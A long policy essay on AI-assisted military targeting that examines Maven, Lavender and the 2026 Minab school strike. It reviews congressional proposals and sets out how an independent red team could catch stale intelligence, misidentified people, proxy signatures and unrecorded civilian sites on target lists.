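The starting figures also fit the Pentagon's plans. The total of about 200 is higher than the 166 posts planned, but the department asked for another 22 in its 2025 budget, and the Army was also using contractors and officers on loan. The Center was to open with about 30 people and grow to between 50 and 70, so 40 is plausible partway through that growth.

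None of these counts lists red-teamers separately, but the number at Central Command can be estimated. The Action Plan gave the command's headquarters at least nine posts: one officer to coordinate the work, two analysts of the civilian environment, four people to assess reports of harm, and two red-teamers. That is close to the ten people reported before the cuts. With one person left, the command cannot have the two red-teamers first planned unless it has found staff from outside the civilian-harm programme. An intelligence or planning staff can appoint its own devil's advocate, but nothing public suggests that this has happened at Central Command.

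Accounts differ on whether anything remains of the policy. Crootof writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and shut the institutions. Just Security says that resources were cut drastically but the legal and policy frameworks remain intact on paper. The staffing figures support the second account, since the centre is still open with nine people. The difference may be slight for a target under review, because if nobody has the job of applying the policy, nobody will use it to question the target folder.

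### What the 2026 proposals ask for

The use of AI in the war with Iran drew Congress's attention back to military targeting. Senators introduced six bills in May and June 2026, and both chambers added provisions on military AI to their drafts of the annual defence authorisation act. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October. Negotiators must then agree on a single text, which typically passes in December or January.

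The table follows Just Security's comparison of these texts. None of the provisions it describes would create a red team for target lists.

| Proposal | Provision closest to adversarial review | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff bill | A commander independently reviews some uses of force | More human review |
| Gillibrand bill | Staff must send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further review | More human review and monitoring |
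| Coons and Reed bill | The Pentagon sorts systems by how much human judgement they need | Human control and testing |
| Kelly bill | Commands keep records of targeting decisions | Human control and training |
| Kelly and Cotton bill | The Pentagon studies how AI affects the skills of its operators | Research |
| Slotkin bill | Error rates must not exceed those of trained people if the Pentagon waives a ban on autonomous weapons | Bans on certain uses |
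| Senate defence authorisation text | Personnel learn to question and override AI outputs | Human control, training and testing |
| House defence authorisation text | The Pentagon rewrites its policy on AI that influences the use of force | Human responsibility and audit trails |

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closest in its wording to proposing a separate team. It would require "independent review and analysis" before a system uses force against targets that nobody has authorised, or takes action likely to hit something its operators did not intend. But the reviewer would be the designated commander, whom the bill defines as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. A red team would need to be independent of the operation as well as the machine, and this officer is responsible for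 the operation.

It is also unclear whether Schiff's bill would cover a platform like Maven. The bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. Its definition includes finding and prioritising potential targets, so a lawyer could argue that software that sends a target list to a headquarters is part of a weapon system, but another could reply that Maven is planning software and does not itself engage targets.

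Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send outputs that look uncertain or anomalous to a person. It would pass over entries like the clinic, whose file contained no warning. The approach would be a sensible way to direct scarce attention if software could detect its own errors.

The Senate's authorisation text would train personnel to question, override or disengage an AI system. This could well reduce automation bias, but a weakness is that the same people would still be responsible for moving targets through the queue. In 2021, Said recommended giving the questioning to someone with no other task.

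Senator Elissa Slotkin's standard, that error rates should be no worse than a trained person's, would have some effect if Congress applied it to target nomination. Just Security notes that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, so that version would have failed. A version that passed could still put a wrong entry on the list.

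The House text may cover more of the process of making a target list than most of the Senate bills do. It applies to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, and calls for systems whose workings inspectors can audit and trace. A reviewer who wanted to challenge an entry on the list would need an audit trail, though the trail alone would not be a review.

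Just Security attributes the gap to the bills' focus, which is mainly on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, while AI can introduce errors much earlier, when analysts develop a target or study a person's movements. The article also criticises the senators for neglecting what the Pentagon learned from its civilian-harm reforms. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would write the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy office into law, but it gives the office no role in checking AI.

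Proposals from outside Congress follow much the same pattern. On 16 September 2026 five witnesses appeared at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. That is a good argument for some further safeguard, but not necessarily for a red team, since Congress could respond with slower operations, more analysts or stricter testing.

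Brown's organisation, Human Rights Watch, had already raised the subject at the United Nations. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for talks in June, warns that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to attack and how much civilian harm to expect. The group has long sought to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross has likewise argued for years that such decisions need human judgement. Both positions concern who decides, and a separate team of critics would be compatible with either.

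Academics have mostly asked for better processes or more information. Shoker and Dorsey want the military to test its models together with the staff who use them, a wider form of model red-teaming. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

Crootof comes closest to the reasoning behind a red team, although she doesn't propose one. She argues that keeping a person in the loop is no solution, partly because of automation bias. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose combat system, on her account, marked an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet in 1988. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the aircraft's size, but shot the airliner down and killed 290 people. She proposes redesigning the whole targeting process, using lessons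 from high-risk industries, and compensating the victims of mistakes so that the military has a reason to prevent them. A red team would fit easily into that redesign, since the *Vincennes* crew had the evidence they needed but nobody whose only job was to use it to challenge the label.

### What a working team would still need settled

A command that wanted to revive the idea would find few instructions in these documents. It would first have to choose the people. The Kabul review favoured somebody sitting with the strike team, who could challenge a theory as it formed. But that person would also share the team's sources, its fatigue and probably its commander. A specialist at a higher headquarters would have more distance, but might hear of the target only after everyone else had settled on it. The ad hoc teams that Action 5.f allows at tactical level are the weakest arrangement, because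 an officer who attacks a colleague's target may soon need that colleague's help.

The reviewers' skills matter as much as their place in the hierarchy. A graduate of the Army's school would know how groups talk themselves into a conclusion, but might not recognise a clinic from above. The Action Plan also created Civilian Environment Teams, which had more of the knowledge needed to identify such sites. Their suggested members were an intelligence analyst, a specialist in local society, a civil engineer and an urban planner. Their job was to describe civilian life for commanders, not to challenge proposed targets. A red team could borrow them or recruit similar people, though recruiting would be slow. An official told Hunke and colleagues that the Pentagon takes seven months on average to replace a civilian employee, and rules that favour veterans and existing government staff had narrowed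 the field of experts.

A reviewer may also need new evidence. In Kabul, a critic could have offered a different reading of the video everyone else had. That would not be enough for the clinic, where the reports in the folder are consistent but all out of date. The reviewer there needs outside evidence, such as a new satellite image or a charity's list of its sites, and ideally the authority to order it. The Pentagon told the Civilian Environment Teams to consider open sources, civil society and foreign governments, but gave its red teams no equivalent instruction.

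To challenge a score on a machine-generated list, the team must also know which calls, contacts or movements produced it. Schiff's bill would require the military to keep records of target-selection data and decision logic, in enough detail to review an attack afterwards. A red team that could read those records before the attack would have much of what it needs.

The remaining choice is when the team acts. A person in the strike cell can help with a target that nobody anticipated. Review of a building that has been in the database for years should begin earlier, because the crew may have only minutes and getting a missing photograph may take days. Objective 5 allows for both by making red-teaming continuous and only sometimes a deliberate step. But if the step is optional, a busy commander can skip it, as commanders can skip vetting. Commanders also decide whether an objection should be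 able to stop a strike.

If a list is scored, a red team could intervene even earlier, before any individual name comes up for approval. It could ask the officers who set the threshold score to show how many civilians that threshold would include. One successful challenge to the threshold could remove hundreds of names, while a reviewer of the finished list has to contest them one at a time.

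## What errors would the team look for, and how would it find them?

A red team would look for entries that name the wrong person or object, rest on stale intelligence, depend on a proxy signature that also fits civilians, or describe a civilian site that nobody has recorded as one. One entry can contain several of these errors. For example, if the database still lists a clinic as a barracks, the entry relies on stale intelligence and describes an unrecorded civilian site.

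The method is much the same for all four. An ordinary reviewer asks whether the evidence fits the entry, and it usually does, because the entry was based on that evidence. But the evidence may fit an innocent explanation equally well. A warehouse would have trucks outside whether it held rockets or flour. So the team works out the most likely way for the entry to be wrong, then looks for something that would be present only if the entry were right, or only if it were wrong in that way. There seems to be no public manual for testing target lists like this, but known mistakes suggest what the tests should be.

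### The wrong object or the wrong person

A computer-vision model labels a shape by its resemblance to the images it learned from. It can mislabel an object when the object is unusual, when the terrain is unlike the training images, or when the enemy has built a decoy.

The comparison of Maven with human analysts, in which Maven was correct 60 per cent of the time and the analysts 84 per cent, comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The analysts were working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report. Other figures for the programme's early years vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the first combat trials. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites a book by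 the journalist Katrina Manson, in which the first models fell below 30 per cent in new terrain and at times below 10 per cent.

The sources seem to conflict on how well Maven works in deserts. According to the Bloomberg summary, it performs worse outside them because its training data emphasised desert scenes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Both could be true, since a model trained on one desert may do badly in another. All these figures are historical and don't show how well Maven performed over Iran in 2026.

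The published comparison also doesn't separate missed targets from false ones, which is the distinction a red team most needs. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a hundred tanks because it overlooked 40 of them. The target list will be too short, but every tank on it will be real. If the model instead labelled 40 tractors as tanks, the list will have 40 wrong entries.

For a single entry, the team would ask what else the object could be. One member could look at the image with the label hidden and list every plausible answer. The team would then look for a feature that distinguishes them, such as the vehicle's length, number of axles, or heat at night. An image from another angle or another kind of sensor may identify the object, but a copy of the same image from a different database would add no new evidence.

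An ordinary reviewer is badly placed to find errors because he sees the machine's label before he has judged the image himself. Once a yellow box marks a truck as a launcher, he has to reject an existing answer, which is harder than reaching his own.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an object that the system has labelled correctly. In October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived, later told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn* and notes that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

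If Barakat's account is correct, the software made no mistake, since there really was a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it. A red-team member could have asked where it had come from and whether it was heading for the compound. There might have been no good answer, because most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, but saying "we don't know" would have been more accurate than calling the vehicle hostile.

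### What happened in Somalia

To test whether detection software reduces such errors, the team can compare civilian deaths before and after the software comes into use. Maven came into use in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared civilian deaths there in the two years on either side of that date, using data from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
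|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4 times. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row is based on roughly nine harmful strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one, so few that the difference in rates could easily be chance.

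Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes made with and without Maven.

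The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi doesn't argue that it did. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which seems right. When asked about the findings, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures don't support that either. Maven may have mattered mainly by supplying more targets, which was one of its purposes. A count of deaths also can't distinguish people misidentified as targets from bystanders.

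To tell whether an error came from a model's label or an analyst's judgement, a red team would need records of individual strikes, and these may not exist. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's technology chief had said that Maven helped identify the targets hit that night. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, and adding one to target entries looks like a fairly simple remedy.

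### When the phone has a new owner

Misidentification of people often begins with a phone. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes a senior Israeli officer, B., as saying that most of the Lavender system's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. Other sources described confusion between people who shared a name and nickname. Human Rights Watch says a phone is an unreliable way to identify someone in a war, because people may suddenly have to change numbers or devices.

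The Israeli check of about 20 seconds, as B. described it, can involve listening to a voice to hear whether it is a man's. A red team would use the same evidence to ask whose voice it is. If the army has older recordings of the suspect, a comparison could settle that. Otherwise the team could look at the phone's history. After a phone passes from one brother to another, its records will probably show calls to different people, nights at a different address and trips to a different workplace, all starting around the same day. If the records contain a break like that, everything before it may be about somebody other than the phone's current user.

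### Intelligence that has gone stale

American commands set an age limit for the information behind a target, but a platform also draws on phone registrations, property records, population figures and old reports, which may have no expiry date. Software can also make their age hard to see. Suppose an analyst saw soldiers at a barracks in 2023, a clerk corrected the spelling of the street in 2025, and the platform retrieved the record this morning. If the screen shows only the latest date, the entry looks a few hours old, even though the evidence that soldiers were there dates from 2023.

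Old and new data can also end up in the same table. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks in Gaza, the data combined recent information about civilian movements and the army's positions with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The data seems to have been used to monitor evacuations and estimate civilian harm, not to nominate targets, though the researchers couldn't confirm how the army used it. Still, the recent movements would have made the whole table look current, and any estimate of how many people remained in a block would have started from a population figure ten years out of date.

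How quickly a record becomes outdated depends on what it describes. If 5 per cent of buildings of a certain kind change use each year, about 14 per cent will have changed after three years and about 40 per cent after ten. A parked launcher may be gone within the hour. A single age limit for all records will therefore be too loose for some targets and needlessly strict for others.

A person's status can also be out of date. One of +972's sources asked whether somebody who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. Another said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two" could be a target. Locations go out of date even faster. The magazine reports that the army several times bombed a house at night when the intended target wasn't in it, because officers hadn't verified his whereabouts in real time. Later in the war, with almost everybody in Gaza displaced, the army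 could rely less on its databases of who lived where.

The team would check when somebody last observed whatever makes each entry on the list a target, and what could have changed since. A reviewer would trace each report back to the original observation, because five reports may all repeat one sighting, much as the reviews before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade repeated one mistake. The team would count a new observation, such as a photograph from this week, as new evidence, but not a new report that cites the old ones.

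A competent reviewer could easily miss this error because nothing in the file is false. The soldiers were there, and the photograph is genuine. Nobody has reported that they left, but perhaps nobody has checked, as seems likely with the school in Minab. Only an adversarial reviewer would treat the lack of any such report as a reason to object to the target.

### Signatures that fit civilians too

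Proxy signatures are harder for the team to challenge, because an entry can be wrong even when the observations behind it are recent, accurate and about the right person. Lavender is the best-documented case, though most of the documentation comes from anonymous officers.

Six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a very similar machine, without naming Lavender, and lists the kinds of data that could go into it: photographs, phone contacts, mobile data, social media connections and information from the battlefield.

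Some civilians look much like fighters in data of this kind. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their patterns of communication resembled a fighter's. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said one reason was that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, labelled as Hamas operatives. If so, some of these errors were systematic, because the developers had taught the system to treat a rescue worker's phone habits as a sign of being a fighter.

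About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved general use of the lists, without requiring anyone to find out why the system had picked a name or to look at the raw intelligence. By the officers' account, the only remaining check on junior targets was a 20-second one to confirm that the person was male, since the armed wings have no women. B. did dozens of these checks a day and felt he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

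The sample of 300 names was large enough to put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, allowing only for chance, but it is unclear what counted as an error. The magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and employs police, but elsewhere treats the 10 per cent counted as errors as people who weren't in the military wing. A policeman might count as correct under the first description and as an error under the second. The staff presumably judged the names against the army's own intelligence, which could contain some of the same mistakes.

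The army also lowered the threshold after the check. B. said that when it ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the system "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". An error rate measured at a high threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among the people a lower one adds, who by definition look less like known fighters. Even if the 10 per cent rate had held for all 37,000 names on the list at its peak, 3,700 of them would have been wrong.

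The Israeli army (IDF) denies most of this. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is a database, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from attacking each target. It gave +972 a similar answer, calling its tools auxiliary.

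Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the systems, but the denial that they make predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of AI about scoring people, though that officer stressed that people make the final decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than accuracy. Some of the officers also said that the mass bombing of junior members ended after the early part of the war.

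B. trusted the statistics far more than the judgement of somebody whose friend had just been killed, and after 7 October everyone in the unit had lost people. A red team should take this defence seriously, because the machine may indeed have been fairer than a grieving person. But the defence supports only scoring people by machine. It doesn't explain why nobody should then look for the one name in ten that was wrong.

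### How a good signature produces a bad list

It is easy to overestimate a signature, because the number that sounds most relevant is how many fighters it catches. Suppose that 2 per cent of a population are fighters, and that a signature catches 90 per cent of them and also fits 1 per cent of everyone else. In a population of 100,000:

- There are 2,000 fighters, and the signature flags 1,800 of them.
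- There are 98,000 civilians, and it flags 980 of them.
- So 980 of the 2,780 people flagged, or about 35 per cent, are civilians.

Because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, a signature that wrongly fits one civilian in a hundred produces a list on which one name in three is a civilian. To cut that share to 10 per cent, the signature would have to fit only about one civilian in 500.

Lowering the threshold quickly raises the share of civilians on the list. If a looser version catches 95 per cent of fighters but also flags 3 per cent of civilians, it adds 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians, making the list about 61 per cent civilian. Checking that each person is male wouldn't fix even the stricter version. If half of the 980 civilians on that list are women, the check removes them, but the list is still 21 per cent civilian. In practice it would probably remove fewer, since police officers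 and people who inherit a brother's phone are mostly men.

Further evidence can help a great deal if it is independent. For example, if some of the original 2,780 people had also been seen at a training camp, and such sightings were ten times as common among fighters as among civilians, only about 5 per cent of those seen there would be civilians. But a chat group and a contact list from the same phone are close to being one fact, because both are wrong if the phone has changed hands. Counting them separately makes a case look much stronger than it is.

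The team asks how many civilians the signature would also fit, and which ones. It could run the signature on known civilian groups, such as ambulance crews, teachers, journalists and phone repairers, and count how many people it flags. For a particular person, it would look for a job or family tie that explains the pattern, and for evidence of fighting that doesn't come from the phone. If the only evidence against someone is a score, the team needs to see what produced it. Human Rights Watch regards Lavender's criteria as technically impossible to scrutinise. If that is right, the team should treat the score as a reason to investigate somebody and give it no weight as evidence that he is a fighter.

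Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency describe SKYNET, a programme that analysed phone data to find al-Qaeda couriers, using habits such as swapping SIM cards. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was among its highest-scoring results. A reporter who interviews militants travels and makes calls rather like a courier. The phone data didn't include Zaidan's job, but anyone who had asked about it would have seen why he scored so highly.

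Physical behaviour can mislead in the same way. Before the 2021 strike in Kabul, the US military watched the aid worker load water jugs into the car and took them for explosives. In November 2023 a family fleeing southern Lebanon had also been loading water jugs before an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that in both cases software trained on car bombs may have matched the scene to an old pattern, though it acknowledges that nobody can know how the targets were selected. That explanation is speculative, but loading heavy containers into a car is a weak signature of a bomb in any case, because a great many families do it in a war with broken water pipes.

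An ordinary reviewer tends to miss this kind of error because the file covers only the person who was flagged. It correctly shows that he matches the pattern, but it leaves out the thousands of people who match it for innocent reasons.

### Civilian sites that nobody recorded

The last kind of error concerns places that are civilian now and may always have been. No-strike lists are supposed to prevent it, but they are likely to omit new clinics, schools that have moved into borrowed buildings and temporary food stores. A war creates more of these sites every week.

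Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow and no-strike zones, including schools and hospitals, in blue. The blue outlines are useful, but a building without one looks as if somebody has checked it, when it may be missing from the data.

The vision models may not fill the gap either. Just Security argues that developers train targeting models mainly to detect threats, and that the red cross, red crescent and other protective emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data. The article infers this and cites no test of a military model. The inference is plausible because much battlefield data consists of combat and lawful targets, and the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test that a system fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present.

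Such a test would be useful, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. Many clinics display no emblem, and an emblem on a wall may be invisible from above. Aid groups use many different logos. Armed groups may also misuse an emblem, although the law prohibits it. Aid work can also look military, even to a careful observer. Relief workers travel in armoured vehicles, store food in guarded compounds to prevent theft, use a lot of radio equipment, and talk regularly to armed groups to avoid being shot at. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a convoy of visibly marked vehicles from the charity World Central Kitchen.

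A system could also generalize too broadly from a real case of misuse. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of fighters using one ambulance or school bus, after which the system treats all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets. No public case of this appears in the sources on Maven or Lavender, so it is best treated as a possibility to test for.

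For these sites, the team would ask who would know if the place were civilian, and whether anyone has asked them. Possible sources include health and education ministries, aid organisations that have sent in their coordinates, local maps, school websites and former residents. The team would also study how people use the site over a day. A rocket store is unlikely to have children arriving at eight and leaving at one, or a queue forming before the doors open. Finding a civilian use doesn't always rule the site out as a target, because fighters may be using the same building, but it does mean that the file was wrong about what the building is and that the estimate of civilian harm was wrong.

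Ordinary reviewers miss such sites because a check against the no-strike list finds no match whether the building is military or civilian but unlisted. The written record should therefore distinguish between searching for civilian use and finding none, and not having searched.

### One nomination, four attacks

Suppose a platform nominates a walled yard on the edge of a town as a rocket store. The entry is dated today and gives three reasons. A vision model found a launcher in the yard two days ago, an intelligence report describes the yard as a militia depot, and four phones belonging to known fighters were in it at some point in the past month. The no-strike list contains nothing at that address. An entry like this would probably pass an ordinary review.

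The team starts with the launcher. An analyst who hasn't seen the label lists three possibilities for the vehicle in the image: a launcher, a mobile crane and a well-drilling rig. The vehicle's length rules out the crane. An image from the previous day shows what seems to be the same vehicle in a field outside the town, with its mast raised for six hours. A launcher crew might conceivably do that, but drilling crews do it routinely. The label is now doubtful but not disproved.

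Next, the team checks the dates. The entry is dated today because that is when the platform assembled it. The intelligence report is a month old, but it cites an earlier report. That earlier report rests on one informant who saw weapons in the yard 26 months ago, and nobody has reported seeing any since.

The fighters' phones look less damaging once the team counts all the visitors. In the same month 310 phones entered the yard, so the fighters' four were 1.3 per cent of the total. At an ordinary garage nearby, fighters carried five of the 290 phones, or 1.7 per cent. Fighters evidently visit other businesses in this town about as often, so their visits don't single out the yard.

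Finally, the team checks whether the yard has a civilian use. The roof has no emblem. A United Nations list of water projects names a drilling contractor in the town but gives no street address. The listing fits the doubts about the vehicle but does not prove that the yard is the contractor's.

The team has three findings to choose from. "Clear" would mean that it had looked for evidence capable of exposing each error, and that this evidence supported the entry. Failing to find a problem wouldn't be enough. "Remove" would mean that the entry is wrong, or that too little of the case survives for any obtainable evidence to save it. The yard is close to that, since none of its three reasons has held up. But one photograph and one telephone call could resolve the question within a day or two, and if the yard does hold rockets the command will want to know. The team therefore chooses "needs new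 evidence", and puts its reasons in writing:

> The current file does not support an attack without new evidence. The vehicle may be a well-drilling rig, so the file needs a daylight image, taken from a low angle, that shows the mast. It also needs a new observation of what the yard contains, because the last reported sighting of weapons was 26 months ago. Visits by fighters' phones should be given no weight, since they are no more common here than at a nearby garage. A drilling contractor works in this town, and the United Nations water office should be asked for the contractor's address without being told why. If the yard belongs to the contractor and the new images show no weapons, the entry should be removed and the site proposed for the no-strike list. The entry should also be removed if nobody has obtained the new evidence within seven days.

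## Would a red team have stopped the strike on the Minab school?

A red team would very likely have recognised the school if it had examined this entry on the target list, because online maps labelled it and satellite images showed a playground. It is much less certain that the team would have reached the entry in time. Before the war, staff were updating the targets that most threatened US forces, and this building was not one of them.

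On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The article appeared in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration and summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

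### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, while Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) dates the dividing wall to about 2017. Around then, the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and murals on the walls, mostly in blue and pink. Officials told the *Times* that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

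When the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed its data to Central Command, its "target coding" still labelled the building as military, and officers at the command used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

Accounts differ on how the United States had classified the building. The Decoder writes that it was classified as a naval facility. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), one person said it was listed as a factory and had been approved as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but didn't know whether US forces had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot.

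At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

### The databases behind the list

That official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA's target records cover thousands of places, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's record.

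Making someone responsible for a record does not give them time to check it. The New York Times reported that the DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. When President Trump made the navy one of the main targets of the war, records that had mattered little for years suddenly became the basis for attacks.

A more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to replace MIDB but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab record was hardly unusual.

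Connecting the databases might have brought the 2019 note to the right people, but that alone wouldn't have made anyone act on it, and commanders did receive a different warning.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Both MIDB and MARS carried clear notices that staff must update information on Iranian targets before using it, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a CNN investigation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also draws on CNN, places the alerts inside the platform that staff use to develop targets. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence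 tied to strike*.

Pentagon leaders were pressing lower-ranking officers for targets, and the staff could not update every one. They began with mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the bombing started, many lower-priority targets had not been updated, and some were based on intelligence that was about ten years old.

This was a reasonable order of work for protecting American troops, since a launcher that nobody can find may fire on them, but it was a poor one for protecting civilians. A listed building that is no longer military poses no danger to US forces, so ranking targets by threat will tend to put it last.

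All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the commanders' account is not public. It is unclear whether a warning was attached to this building or to Iranian records in general, which affects how easy it was to ignore.

### What is known of the investigation

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered a third-stage review, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. They linked the decision not to order one to the White House's anger over a 2025 third-stage review that contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

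A US official said instead that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies that would normally do the review might have had a role in the strike. This concern has some merit, since the DIA would have been examining the results of its own data. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time.

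The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect nothing before the midterm elections on 3 November. No release has come to light since.

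The best guide to the contents is therefore what officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. As Erfan relays it, they described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff, and overreliance on AI by people short of time. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

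### How much the software had to do with it

Other officials thought the mistake was probably an ordinary human error, The New York Times reported in March, although investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused it. The newspaper compared the error with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after which the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was stretched.

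Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the analysts who compile target lists for missing the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Albergotti also argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human-led process. That may be true of a system asked to search the internet for signs of a school, but it was evidently not true of the system in use.

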